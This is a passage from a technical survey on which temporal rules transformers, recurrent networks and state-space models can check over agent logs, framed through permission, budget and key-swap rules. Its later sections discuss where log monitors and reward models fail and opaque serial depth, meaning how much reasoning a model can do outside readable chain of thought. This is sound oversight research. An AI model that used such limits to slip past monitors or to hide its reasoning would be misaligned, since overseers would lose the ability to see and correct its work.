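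Rounding keeps these transformers inside the past-only fragment. At fixed precision, a softmax can give non-zero weight to only a limited number of positions, and the sum in its denominator can take only finitely many values. A head's output therefore depends only on how many earlier positions hold each kind of vector, counted up to a fixed cap. The fragment can express such capped counts. For example, P(Approve ∧ P Approve) means there have been at least two approvals.

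Capped counts are not enough to identify the latest event. Suppose an administrator repeatedly grants and revokes a permission. The first few grants differ in what precedes them, so the first layer can give them different vectors. Once the counts reach the cap, every new grant has the same capped counts before it and gets the same vector. The same happens in each later layer after more repetitions. From then on, the latest grant has the same vector as many older ones, so it gets the same score. One more revocation only raises a count that is already above the cap.

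Rounding also causes a problem for the other half of the theorem, which requires computing the operator P. A natural way to compute P Approve is to spread a head's weight evenly over all earlier approvals. But with eight binary places, as in the earlier example, each weight rounds to zero once more than 512 approvals share the total. After 600 approvals the head would return 0, the same as if there had been none. Li and Cotterell fix this with a second layer. The network flags each approval at which the first head still detects an earlier one, here the 2nd to the 513th. A second head then checks for flagged approvals, which never number more than 512, and the network reports an approval if either head detects one.

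### The order rule and the last-setting rule as automata

The order rule can be written in the past-only fragment as ¬P(Pay ∧ ¬P Approve). In the trace "log in, pay, approve, pay", P Approve is false at the first payment and true at the second. The first payment therefore satisfies Pay ∧ ¬P Approve, so the formula is false at the end marker.

Li and Cotterell prove that a rule belongs to the past-only fragment exactly when the smallest finite automaton that checks it never returns to a state it has left. The order rule's automaton has three states: "no approval yet", "approved" and "violated". From the first state, an approval moves it to "approved" and a payment moves it to "violated", and it never leaves either of those states.

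The automaton for the last-setting rule also has three states: "not permitted", "permitted" and "violated". A grant moves it from "not permitted" to "permitted", and a revocation moves it back. An administrator can repeat this forever, so the rule is outside the fragment.

A lemma in the same paper turns this into specific traces on which a checker must fail. For a past-only formula with at most K nested operators, consider these two traces:

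- K rounds of "grant, revoke", then a grant, then a restricted action
- K rounds of "grant, revoke", then a restricted action

The first trace meets the last-setting rule and the second breaks it, but the formula gives the same result on both. P requires only that a suitable position exist somewhere earlier, so any grant or revocation in the last rounds can be replaced by the matching one a round earlier, and each nested operator uses up at most one round. Every softmax transformer of this kind is equivalent to a past-only formula, so for each one there is some K at which it must get one of the two traces wrong. The theorem does not guarantee that K is small, and for a large network the K from the proof could exceed the length of any real log. Even so, trained transformers failed on a closely related rule, whether a string ends in a particular symbol, when tested on strings of at most 500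 symbols.

The last-setting rule is closely related to the flip-flop language, which researchers use to test whether networks can track a stored bit. A string in this language contains instructions to write a bit, read it or ignore it, and every "read" must return the bit from the most recent "write". A grant corresponds to writing 1, a revocation to writing 0, and a restricted action to a "read" that returns 1. Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that transformers struggle with this language. Jerad and colleagues suggest that this is because softmax attention cannot locate the most recent "write".

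Li and Cotterell extend their result to language models, so the limit also applies to a transformer that generates events instead of judging them. An agent built this way would either take a restricted action after some history that doesn't permit it or fail to take one after some history that does.

### What local attention adds

Many models combine ordinary global heads with local heads, which can attend only to the previous k positions. Developers usually do this to save computation, but it also changes what the network can check. Li and Cotterell (2026), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*, match each combination exactly to a logic, again for softmax at fixed precision without position vectors. They write Y for "at the position just before" and Y≤k for "at one of the previous k positions".

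| Heads | Temporal operators | Order rule | Last-setting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global only | P | Yes | No |
| Local only | Y≤k | No | No |
| Global and local | P and Y≤k | Yes | No, if other events can intervene |

The verdict of a network with only local heads depends only on a fixed number of events at the end of the trace, so the network misses an unapproved payment further back. A hybrid network, which combines both kinds of head, can check, for example, whether an approval is ever followed immediately by a payment. Neither kind of head alone can check this at every trace length.

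The smallest window, k = 1, is the most powerful because it lets a head read the previous event exactly. A head with a window of two can detect an approval among the last two events but can't identify which of them it was. However, covering the last four events with k = 1 takes up to four layers instead of one. Suitable position vectors can remove the smallest window's advantage by letting a head with a larger window identify the nearest position.

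Hybrid attention does not make the last-setting rule expressible in general. According to Li and Cotterell, a rule cannot be expressed with P and Y together exactly when its smallest automaton has two states such that it can go from each to the other, and some sequence of events leaves it in place in both. The last-setting automaton goes back and forth between "not permitted" and "permitted", and a log-in changes neither. Intuitively, if enough log-ins separate the settings from the actions, every local head near an action attends only to log-ins.

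The outcome changes if the trace contains only grants, revocations and restricted actions. The first forbidden action then always comes directly after a revocation or at the start of the trace, since any earlier forbidden action would be the first. A hybrid network with a window of one can detect both cases. Global heads alone still cannot detect them, because the automaton still moves back and forth.

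### Building a checker for permissions

A company that wants a softmax transformer to check permissions mainly needs to know whether a permission can lapse. One-time approvals fit the past-only fragment. Consent that a user can withdraw, sessions that end, and locks that open and close all have the same back-and-forth automaton as the last-setting rule. If the checker is a reward model, then after a long history of changes it may give the same score to an action taken under a valid permission and to one taken after the permission was revoked. Training on that score would not discourage the second action.

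The most direct remedy is to make attention favour recent events. Hard attention that breaks ties by choosing the rightmost position would do this exactly. Jerad and colleagues point out that some position encodings approximate it, such as ALiBi, which lowers each score in proportion to distance. But at fixed precision the penalty can take only finitely many values, so beyond some distance all settings get the same penalty and tie again.

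Position vectors that repeat every m positions do not help. An administrator or an agent could follow each change of setting with m − 1 irrelevant events, so that all grants and revocations have the same position vector. The lemma about the two traces then still applies if we treat each event and its position vector as a single symbol. In the experiments by Li and Cotterell, the common sinusoidal and rotary encodings also failed to make up for missing local heads.

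Changing the log may be easier than changing the network. If a labelling function drops irrelevant events, hybrid attention can check the rule. A better option is to have the program that writes the log record the current setting next to each restricted action. The checker would then only have to look for an action marked "revoked", but the program would have to track the setting reliably. Limiting the number of changes also works. If a permission can change at most ten times, the automaton can have a separate state for each period between changes, so it never needs to return to an earlier state.

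More precise counting would not solve the problem. To judge a restricted action at the end of a trace, we need to know whether the latest setting was a grant. Theorists write this condition as the language Σ\*be\*, meaning any sequence of events, then a grant b, then only irrelevant events e. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, list this language among those that C-RASP cannot express, even though a C-RASP program can count earlier events without limit.

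## Transformers that count, and the limit on a single pass

None of the transformers described so far can check the budget rule. Hard attention reads one position at a time, and softmax attention that rounds its weights can count only up to a cap, but the number of approvals has no limit. A softmax head that keeps its weights precise can do better, because averaging over past positions is a form of counting.

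### Counting by averaging

Suppose a head gives every position the same score, and the trace begins with a start marker. At position i, softmax then spreads the weight evenly over i + 1 positions: the marker and the i events so far. If the value vectors hold a 1 for each payment and a 0 for everything else, the head returns

(payments so far) / (i + 1).

A second head returns the corresponding fraction for approvals. At each position the two fractions have the same denominator, so payments outnumber approvals exactly when the payment fraction is larger. The feed-forward network can test this by subtracting one fraction from the other, without knowing i.

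The difference can be as small as 1/(i + 1), which is 0.0001 after 9,999 events, but later layers need a clear yes or no. Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, solve this with layer normalization, a standard step that shifts and rescales each position's vector so that its entries have a fixed mean and spread. Their network stores every value next to its negative, so the mean is always zero and normalization only rescales the vector. This rescaling cancels the factor 1/(i + 1). The construction needs no position vectors.

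### The budget rule as a program

C-RASP describes what a transformer with heads of this kind can compute. A program is a list of lines, and each line assigns a truth value or a whole number to every position i. A truth-valued line can test which event occurs at i, combine earlier lines with "not" and "and", or compare two numbers. A number-valued line can count the positions up to and including i at which an earlier line is true, and this count is written #[j ≤ i]. It can also add, subtract, take a minimum or maximum, or choose between two numbers depending on a truth value. The program's verdict is the value of its last line at the last position.

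The budget rule takes five lines:

    approvals(i)  := #[j ≤ i] Approve(j)
    payments(i)   := #[j ≤ i] Pay(j)
    excess(i)     := approvals(i) < payments(i)
    violations(i) := #[j ≤ i] excess(j)
    compliant(i)  := violations(i) = 0

This is Yang and Chiang's program for balanced brackets, with approvals as opening brackets and payments as closing brackets, but without the final test that the two totals are equal. Here is how it runs on a trace with one payment too many in the middle.

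| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | approve | pay | pay | approve | approve |
| Approvals so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Payments so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Excess | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Violations so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

By the end there are more approvals than payments, so comparing the final totals would miss the violation. The second count preserves it.

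Yang and Chiang also define a temporal logic, K_t[#], and prove that it can express exactly the same rules as C-RASP. Its formulas compare sums and differences of counts, and each count #[φ] ranges over the positions up to the current one where φ holds. The budget rule becomes

#[ #[Approve] < #[Pay] ] = 0.

If a line of the program uses an operation that the logic lacks, the translation into a formula splits that line into cases. For example, "x ≤ min(y, z)" becomes "x ≤ y and x ≤ z".

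The depth of a formula is the number of counts nested inside one another, and a formula of depth k compiles into a transformer with at most k layers. The budget rule has depth two, and no formula of depth one can express it. A formula of depth one can depend only on the last event and on how often each event occurs in total. The traces "approve, pay, approve" and "pay, approve, approve" have the same last event and the same totals, but only the first meets the rule.

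### Counting and order

C-RASP can express everything in the past-only fragment of LTL by counting events. For example, "approve at some earlier point" holds if there has been at least one approval so far, or at least two if the current event is an approval. C-RASP can also express rules that LTL cannot, such as "a block of requests, then equally many approvals, then equally many payments".

LTL, in turn, can express rules that C-RASP cannot. In 2024 Yang and Chiang wrote only that C-RASP and first-order logic seemed incomparable. They suspected that C-RASP cannot express "two approvals in a row", which first-order logic can. Two of the example rules, the last-setting rule and the budget rule, show that LTL and C-RASP are incomparable, since LTL can express only the first of these and C-RASP only the second.

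The even-toggle rule is outside both, as Lin and Barcelo report for K_t[#]. The key-swap rule must therefore also be outside both. If the same two people repeatedly swap the master key, it ends with its first holder exactly when the number of swaps is even, so any checker for the key-swap rule could also check the even-toggle rule.

| Rule | Past-only fragment | LTL | C-RASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
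| Last-setting | No | Yes | No |
| Budget | No | No | Yes |
| Even-toggle | No | No | No |
| Key-swap | No | No | No |

A single transformer that checks both permissions and budgets therefore needs some attention heads that find the latest setting and others that average.

### Each extra layer adds rules

The 2024 results showed that every C-RASP program has an equivalent softmax transformer, but the translation back into C-RASP worked only for transformers that round every number, and those cannot count past a fixed limit. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) closes this gap. Attention divides one sum over the past by another, and the paper keeps both sums exact and rounds only the quotient. Softmax transformers of this kind, without position vectors, match C-RASP exactly, with k layers corresponding to depth k. The transformers that Li and Cotterell matched to the past-only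 fragment differ mainly in that they also round inside attention.

An attention head can compare two counts correctly even when the quotient is rounded. Let u be the smallest positive number that the network can store, and suppose a head averages over only payments and approvals. If each payment has the value u and each approval has the value 0, the exact average is u times the share of payments. This rounds to u if payments outnumber approvals and to 0 otherwise, provided that ties round down.

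Such networks can be small. According to *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026), a transformer that runs a C-RASP program needs about two numbers per position for each variable in the program, plus a constant. The budget rule therefore needs two layers and a short vector at each position.

Other rules need more layers. Suppose a document's log contains only drafting and reviewing events, and a procedure requires exactly k alternating stretches of the two, starting with drafting. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang prove that, for every k above one, k layers can check this and k − 1 layers cannot.

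In the proof, a trace is a path on a grid, with one step right for each drafting event and one step up for each reviewing event. An innermost comparison in a formula, such as "twice the drafts are at most three times the reviews", divides the grid along a straight line. A formula has only finitely many of these comparisons, so a large enough grid contains a large rectangle that none of the lines cross. The innermost comparisons keep the same truth values while the path stays inside this rectangle. If we fix the parts of the trace before and after the rectangle, we can replace these comparisons with simpler tests that do not count, which reduces the formula's depth by one.

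Each repetition uses up only one more stretch of the trace. The argument starts from depth k − 1 and ends with a formula of depth one and a middle part of the trace that is still free. That formula must accept the trace when the middle part is "review, draft" and reject it when the middle part is "draft, review", because the second version has two extra stretches. But both versions have the same totals, so a formula of depth one cannot tell them apart.

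The same paper proves a similar hierarchy, with a different family of rules, for transformers with sinusoidal, rotary or ALiBi position encodings. In its experiments, transformers without position encodings were trained to predict which events could come next in a trace of this kind, a task that needs two fewer layers than checking a whole trace. With four stretches, a one-layer network got every prediction right on 22 per cent of the test traces, and a two-layer network did so on all of them. The results matched the theory less closely for longer procedures. With twelve stretches, ten layers should be enough, but the trained ten-layer network got every prediction right on only 62 per cent of the traces.

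### The ceiling on a single pass

Production models use position vectors and do not follow the rounding scheme that makes the match with C-RASP exact, so they may be able to check rules outside C-RASP, and an upper bound has to cover these models too. In *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) prove an upper bound for transformers whose precision grows in proportion to log n. Every such transformer has an equivalent sentence in first-order logic with majority quantifiers, and therefore an equivalent uniform TC⁰ circuit family.

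They argue that this precision is more realistic than a fixed number of bits. With p bits in total, a floating-point format can give non-zero weight to at most 2^(2^p) positions, a theoretical limit that is far off in practice. They estimate that the common bfloat16 format can spread attention evenly over about 10⁴² positions, the ordinary 16-bit format over about 10⁸, and an 8-bit format over only about 2,000.

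The proof replaces each part of the transformer with a circuit. Threshold circuits of constant depth can multiply two numbers, divide them, compute exp to the required precision, and add n numbers at once. A layer combines a fixed number of these steps, and the transformer has a fixed number of layers, so the whole circuit has constant depth. Merrill and Sabharwal also give all the parts a common size, which makes the wiring regular enough for a very simple procedure to generate the circuit for each n.

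More numerical precision does not raise this limit. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC^0* (Chiang, 2024) proves the same bound for softmax transformers whose number of bits grows like any polynomial in n. The bound also holds for softmax transformers with exact real numbers, provided that the final score always differs from the threshold by at least 2^(-p(n)) for some polynomial p. To escape the bound, a reward model would have to separate good traces from bad ones by an extremely small margin.

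### Padding makes the match exact

Merrill and Sabharwal expected that ordinary transformers cannot express everything in this logic. Attention compares pairs of positions, so a layer's computation on a trace of n symbols grows as n², while a TC⁰ circuit may have n⁵ or n¹⁰ gates. Appending blank symbols to the trace before the transformer runs gives it more positions to compute with. These padding symbols contain no information, but each has its own vector.

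Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) show in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that transformers with polynomially many padding symbols can compute everything in uniform TC⁰. For a formula with k variables and an input of length n, they add n^k symbols, one for each way of assigning positions to the variables. Each symbol's vector stores which subformulas are true under its assignment. To evaluate "for most x", an attention head averages over the symbols whose assignments differ only in x. Each layer handles one level of nesting. For a log of 1,000 events and a formula with three variables, the construction adds a billion symbols.

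This theorem concerns average-hard attention. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, ask which modelling choices matter once there is padding. For a fixed number of layers, only precision does:

| Precision | Padded transformers can check |
|---|---|
| Constant | Exactly the rules in AC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Exactly the rules in TC⁰ |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the rules in TC⁰ |

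Choosing softmax or average-hard attention doesn't change what the transformers can check, and neither does widening their vectors. The only condition is that each vector has at least about log n bits in total, the minimum for telling n positions apart. Adding layers as the trace grows, however, lets padded transformers check more.

These results allow a different transformer for each trace length, as long as a procedure with logarithmic memory can construct it. The softmax construction makes attention sharper as traces get longer. Svete and colleagues leave open whether a single softmax transformer for all lengths could match one with average-hard attention. They also conjecture that without padding, transformers of modest size cannot express everything in the full circuit classes.

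The expressive power of an ordinary softmax transformer therefore lies between C-RASP and TC⁰. Adding polynomial amounts of padding, width or precision does not let it compute a rule outside TC⁰, because the upper bound already allows for them.

### Five keys and a logical formula

The key-swap rule is probably harder to check in a single pass than the budget rule, even though it needs only five states and the budget rule needs an unbounded count. This is because, by Barrington's theorem, a log of key swaps can encode the evaluation of any logical formula.

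The five people are numbered 1 to 5, and A and B are two yes-or-no facts. If A is true, the keys rotate from person 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and later rotate back. If B is true, the same happens among persons 3, 4 and 5. Each rotation takes two swaps. The table shows who holds the master key, which starts with person 2.

| | A's rotation | B's rotation | A's reversal | B's reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
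| A and B true | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Only A true | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Only B true | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Neither true | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The master key ends with someone else exactly when A and B are both true, so its final holder gives the value of "A and B". The block's overall effect is a rotation among persons 2, 3 and 5 when both are true, and no overall change otherwise. The block can therefore replace A or B in a larger block. Adding a rotation that always happens gives "not". Each level of nesting makes the log about four times as long, so a formula whose depth is proportional to log n becomes a log of polynomial length.

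NC¹ consists of the problems that formulas of polynomial size can solve, and such formulas can always be rearranged to have logarithmic depth. If TC⁰ circuits could check the key-swap rule, they could evaluate all of these formulas, and TC⁰ would equal NC¹. *Topology inside NC^1* (Allender, Pochuev and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of Barrington's construction that is almost identical to the key-swap rule. A single 1 starts in the first of five positions, each instruction either swaps the contents of two positions or does nothing, and the program accepts if the 1 ends in the first position.

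The construction fails with four people because after a few levels of nesting the blocks no longer move anything. The four-key rule and the even-toggle rule both belong to ACC⁰, the class of constant-depth circuits that can also test whether a count is divisible by a fixed number. Chiang recounts that every rule a finite automaton can check is either in ACC⁰ or complete for NC¹. Average-hard transformers with suitable position vectors can check every such rule in ACC⁰. Adding a fifth person with a fifth key therefore turns a rule that a transformer can check in a single pass into one that it probably cannot.

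An agent could produce such a log without meaning to. Suppose one of five files contains a secret, and the agent swaps the files' names two at a time. A monitor that reads only the log must track that file through every swap.

The limit applies to a fixed network that must handle logs of every length. A deep transformer could in principle handle long logs by combining swaps in pairs, as an NC¹ circuit does, but each doubling of the log requires another round of combining. Letting the model write out the current holder after each swap avoids the limit, because the model then makes more than one pass.

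### Which limits are proved

The limit on the key-swap rule assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, which no one has proved. If they are equal, the padding theorem guarantees that some padded transformer can check the rule. The limit on the leak-path rule is also conditional. A transformer that reads a permission graph as a list of arrows cannot check that rule in a single pass unless TC⁰ equals NL.

A proof that TC⁰ differs from NC¹ still looked distant in September 2026. Allender and colleagues note that nobody knows whether constant-depth circuits with AND, OR and divisibility gates for a composite number such as 6 could solve every problem in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. The circuits for different input lengths may be unrelated. Separating TC⁰ from NC¹ in this same setting would have answered that question.

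AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted one standard conjecture that autumn, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the logic problem 3-SAT requires exponential time. Neither the refutation nor the proof of VP ≠ VNP settles whether TC⁰ equals NC¹. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) wrote that the refutation had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent, and that the proof of VP ≠ VNP had raised it to 96. The refutation is a reason not to treat what most experts believe as proven, including what they believe about TC⁰ and NC¹.

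Many other limits on transformers do not depend on any conjecture.

| Single-pass transformer | What it cannot do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hard attention, or softmax with constant precision throughout | Check the budget, even-toggle or key-swap rule | Proved |
| Softmax with exact sums inside attention, no position vectors | Check the last-setting, even-toggle or key-swap rule | Proved |
| The same, with k layers | Check for exactly k + 1 alternating stretches | Proved |
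| Softmax with precision proportional to log n | Compute the permanent of a matrix of 0s and 1s | Proved |
| The same | Check the key-swap rule | Unless TC⁰ = NC¹ |
| The same | Check the leak-path rule | Unless TC⁰ = NL |

The permanent can count the ways to assign n tasks to n agents when each agent has clearance for only some of the tasks. Merrill and Sabharwal derive the limit on a single pass from the uniformity of their circuits.

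Another proved limit needs weaker assumptions about the network. As Yang and colleagues recount, Chen and colleagues showed in 2025 that a softmax transformer with k layers needs a width that grows polynomially with the input length to apply k + 1 functions in sequence. With k + 1 layers, a modest width is enough. The result holds even if developers choose new weights for every input length.

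## Recurrent networks and transformers that write out intermediate steps

A recurrent network and a transformer with chain of thought can both take more sequential steps on a longer trace, so the limit on a single pass does not apply to them. Both can check the key-swap rule on logs of any length. But the recurrent network keeps its intermediate results in a hidden state, while the transformer writes them out as text that an overseer can read.

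### Recurrent networks as finite automata

At event t, a recurrent network computes its new state from the old state and the event:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ).

If the state consists of m numbers with p bits each, there are at most 2^(pm) states, and f gives the next state for each state and event. This makes the network a finite automaton, so it can check only regular languages.

It can check all of them if its state holds enough numbers. For the key-swap rule, five people can make ten different swaps, and the network can keep one number for each of the 50 combinations of a holder q and a latest swap e. Each number is updated to max(0, a + b − 1), where b is 1 if the current event is e, and a is 1 if the master key was with the person from whom e moves it to q. After each swap, exactly one of the 50 numbers is 1, and its q is the current holder. Rounding errors cannot build up because all the numbers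 are 0 or 1. The even-toggle rule works the same way with two states.

A network with finitely many states cannot check the budget rule. If it has K states, at least two of the traces with 0, 1, 2, …, K approvals must lead to the same state, say those with 3 and 8 approvals. After 8 payments, the network is in the same state in both cases, although the first trace breaks the rule and the second meets it.

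In practice K is enormous, and how the hardware rounds matters more. A network could keep the number of approvals minus the number of payments in one entry. But in 32-bit floating point, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so the entry stops growing at 16,777,216. Further approvals go uncounted, and later payments can trigger a false alarm. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) attributes a long-standing disagreement about what recurrent networks can compute to different assumptions about arithmetic. Some researchers assumed exact arithmetic and proved that these networks can compute anything a Turing machine can, while others assumed a fixed number of bits and proved that they are only finite automata.

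### State-space models

Recurrent networks are slow to train on long traces because each update has to wait for the one before it. State-space models, such as Mamba, remove the nonlinear function from the update:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ.

The state is then the sum, over all events j, of Bⱼxⱼ multiplied by all the later matrices A. Hardware can compute these products and sums in parallel.

This parallelism limits what the models can compute. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) studies two common designs at precision proportional to log n. In the first, A is the same at every event, so the products are powers of one matrix. In the second, which includes Mamba, A may depend on the event but is diagonal, so multiplying the matrices only requires multiplying ordinary numbers. Constant-depth threshold circuits can compute both kinds of product, which places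 the models in TC⁰ along with single-pass transformers. Unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, these models cannot check the key-swap rule.

Merrill and colleagues also trained networks to combine long sequences of rearrangements of five items. A one-layer recurrent network learned the task. Transformers and both kinds of state-space model did not learn it with a fixed number of layers. They also did worse than recurrent networks on easier tasks that TC⁰ circuits can solve.

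A diagonal matrix can rescale the entries of the state but cannot move a value from one entry to another. If A can depend on the event and need not be diagonal, the update can exchange two entries at each swap, so the state always records who holds the master key. When Merrill and colleagues made this change, a single layer learned to combine rearrangements. They left open whether such models are practical for large-scale language modelling, and multiplying full matrices takes a lot of computation. A swap matrix has only one non-zero number in each column, so forms that need less computation are possible. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) explores this approach.

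Nowak and colleagues show that what a model can compute can depend as much on its arithmetic as on its matrix. In a diagonal model, each event changes every entry z of the state to az + b, where a and b depend on the event. If a is never negative, the update preserves order in floating point: a larger z never leads to a smaller result. When the same event repeats, z therefore moves in only one direction until it stops. Once the first layer has stopped, the second receives a constant input and also stops, and so on through the network. After enough toggles in a row, another toggle changes nothing, so the model cannot check the even-toggle rule.

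Sarrof and colleagues stated this limit in 2024 for finite precision in general, but unsigned integers that wrap around avoid it. With four bits, a model can start at 15 and add 8 at each toggle, which gives 7, then 15, then 7 again. In floating point, allowing a = −1 also avoids the limit, because each toggle can then change the sign of z.

Neither change lets a diagonal model count modulo 3. When a block of events repeats, the model's state can cycle only with a period of 1, 2, 4 or another power of two. Suppose person 1 starts with the master key and the log repeats "1 swaps with 2, 2 swaps with 3". The key returns to person 1 after every third repetition, so no diagonal model with fixed precision can check the key-swap rule. This result requires no assumption about TC⁰ and NC¹.

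| Model at fixed precision | Last-setting | Even-toggle | Key-swap | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Diagonal, floating point, a never negative | Yes | No | No | No |
| Diagonal, floating point, a may be negative | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Diagonal, unsigned integers that wrap around | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Full matrix that depends on the event | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

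All of these models can easily check the last-setting rule, although softmax transformers without position vectors cannot. At a grant or a revocation, the model sets a to 0 and b to the new setting. At every other event it sets a to 1 and b to 0, which leaves the setting unchanged.

Nowak and colleagues also point out that the TC⁰ bound for models with a constant matrix depends on the hardware computing a linear update. Some integer hardware clamps results to a range, such as −100 to 100. If the update ends by subtracting 100 and then adding 100, a value of −30 becomes −100 and then 0, while 30 becomes −70 and then 30 again. The hardware has computed max(0, z), although the formula only adds and subtracts. With this nonlinearity, the model can simulate any finite automaton.

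### What each written step adds

When a transformer uses chain of thought, the last symbol it writes is its verdict. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that if a Turing machine can check a rule on inputs of length n in t(n) steps, where t(n) is at least n, a transformer can check it by writing about t(n) symbols. Each symbol records one step of the machine: its new state, what it wrote on its tape, and which way it moved. One attention head averages the moves so far to find the current place on the tape, and another finds the latest record for that place. The theorem assumes average-hard attention and precision proportional to the logarithm of the total length.

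| Written symbols for a trace of n events | What a transformer can check |
|---|---|
| None | Only rules in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Only rules in L |
| Proportional to n | All regular languages, the budget rule and more |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the rules in P |
| Unlimited | Every rule that a Turing machine can recognize |

Letting a transformer write logarithmically many intermediate symbols adds little to what it can compute. Ten binary symbols, for example, can form only 1,024 texts, about one for each event in a log of 1,000. For any fixed alphabet, the number of texts of length proportional to log n is polynomial in n. A constant-depth circuit can test all of them in parallel to find the one that the transformer would write, so these transformers also stay within TC⁰. They therefore still cannot check the key-swap rule unless TC⁰ equals NC¹.

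Linearly many symbols are enough for the key-swap rule, because a Turing machine can run any finite automaton in n steps on an input of length n. Polynomially many are enough for the leak-path rule, because it is in P. Li and colleagues proved in 2024 that a constant-precision transformer can evaluate any Boolean circuit with T gates by writing T symbols, one for each gate's output, though it may need different weights for each input length.

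Transformers keep gaining power as they write more than n symbols. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) prove in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that for any reasonable bound r(n) ≥ n and any ε > 0, transformers can solve more problems with r(n)^(1+ε) written symbols than with r(n). For example, a transformer can check some rules with n^1.01 symbols but not with any fixed multiple of n.

Turing machines and transformers can simulate each other with a polynomial slowdown, so the classical time hierarchy theorem already separates r(n) from r(n)⁹. Le and colleagues sharpen this result by padding the input with blank symbols. If raising r(n) to the power 1 + ε added nothing, then by padding, the next increase would add nothing either, and repeating the argument would contradict the coarser separation. The proof does not rely on any unproved conjecture, but it also does not identify any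 familiar rule that requires the extra steps.

### The key-swap rule, one line per swap

Suppose person 1 starts with the master key and the log contains four swaps. The checker writes one line after each.

| Swap | 1 and 3 | 2 and 5 | 3 and 4 | 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line the checker writes | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Lines if the second is wrong | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

To write a line, the transformer reads the previous line and the next swap. If the swap includes the person named on the previous line, it writes the other person's number. Otherwise it repeats the previous line. As in the recurrent network, there are only 50 combinations of holder and swap, so a few layers are enough for a log of any length. The last line is 1, so the log meets the rule.

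The single-pass ceiling therefore does not limit a checker that reasons in text, but its verdict depends on every written step being right. A swap never moves two different holders to the same person, so one wrong line makes every later line wrong, as the last row of the table shows. If each line is right with probability 0.999, independently of the others, the text for a log of 1,000 swaps has about a 37 per cent chance of containing no errors. Mistakes do less damage under the last-setting rule, because the next grant or revocation corrects a wrong line.

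### Opaque serial depth

The result also applies to the agent under oversight. If an agent can do only a limited amount of serial work between written symbols, it must write down part of any longer computation. Korbak and colleagues used this argument in 2025 to explain why overseers can learn something from a model's chain of thought.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how much serial computation a model can do between points that a person could read. It treats everything the model does in response to a prompt, including all its passes, as one large circuit, and marks the points whose contents a person could read, such as the written symbols. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between marked points that passes through no other marked point. Because many circuits can compute the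 same function, the definition uses the shallowest circuit whose size is polynomial in the number of parameters. The size limit excludes giant lookup tables, which can be shallow without doing any reasoning.

Gates combine at most two numbers at a time, so adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps. Consider a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output:

- The first hidden layer needs one step to multiply and one to apply max(0, z), which makes 2.
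- The second needs one step to multiply, two to add four numbers and one for max(0, z), which makes 4.
- The output needs one step to multiply and two to add, which makes 3.

The total is 9. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds by hand, ranging from 4,490 for the smallest of four Gemma 3 models to 11,662 for the largest. Their automatic calculator gives bounds about 28 per cent higher, but takes seconds instead of hours.

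The next table shows how the bounds grow, up to a constant factor, for a model with L layers and vectors of D numbers that processes T symbols. In the third row, C is the number of hidden reasoning steps.

| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | L(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D |
| Transformer that feeds hidden vectors back to itself instead of text | C · L(log T + log D) |
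| Model with a lasting memory of unreadable vectors | No bound in L, T and D |

Because the recurrent network can follow key swaps in its hidden state, its reasoning is harder to read. A designer who adds recurrence to improve state tracking also lets the model do long computations without writing them out.

Even with a low bound, some long tasks need not appear in the text. Key swaps can be combined in pairs, so a log of a million swaps takes only about 20 rounds, which fit within a path thousands of steps long. The argument is stronger for problems that seem to resist parallel work. One example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues is planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of choosing actions under uncertainty. Under widely believed conjectures, no circuit of logarithmic depth can solve this problem.

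The measurement also depends on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two tests: whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what is recorded there, and whether training pushed the contents towards human language. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turn the second into a stricter definition. A written symbol counts only if

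- the model learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand,
- developers have not added outputs without such an origin, such as hidden vectors or invented symbols, and
- they have not changed the model to treat its text as another kind of data, such as an encoding of hidden vectors.

For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and S symbols of context, the resulting depth is roughly

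L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17).

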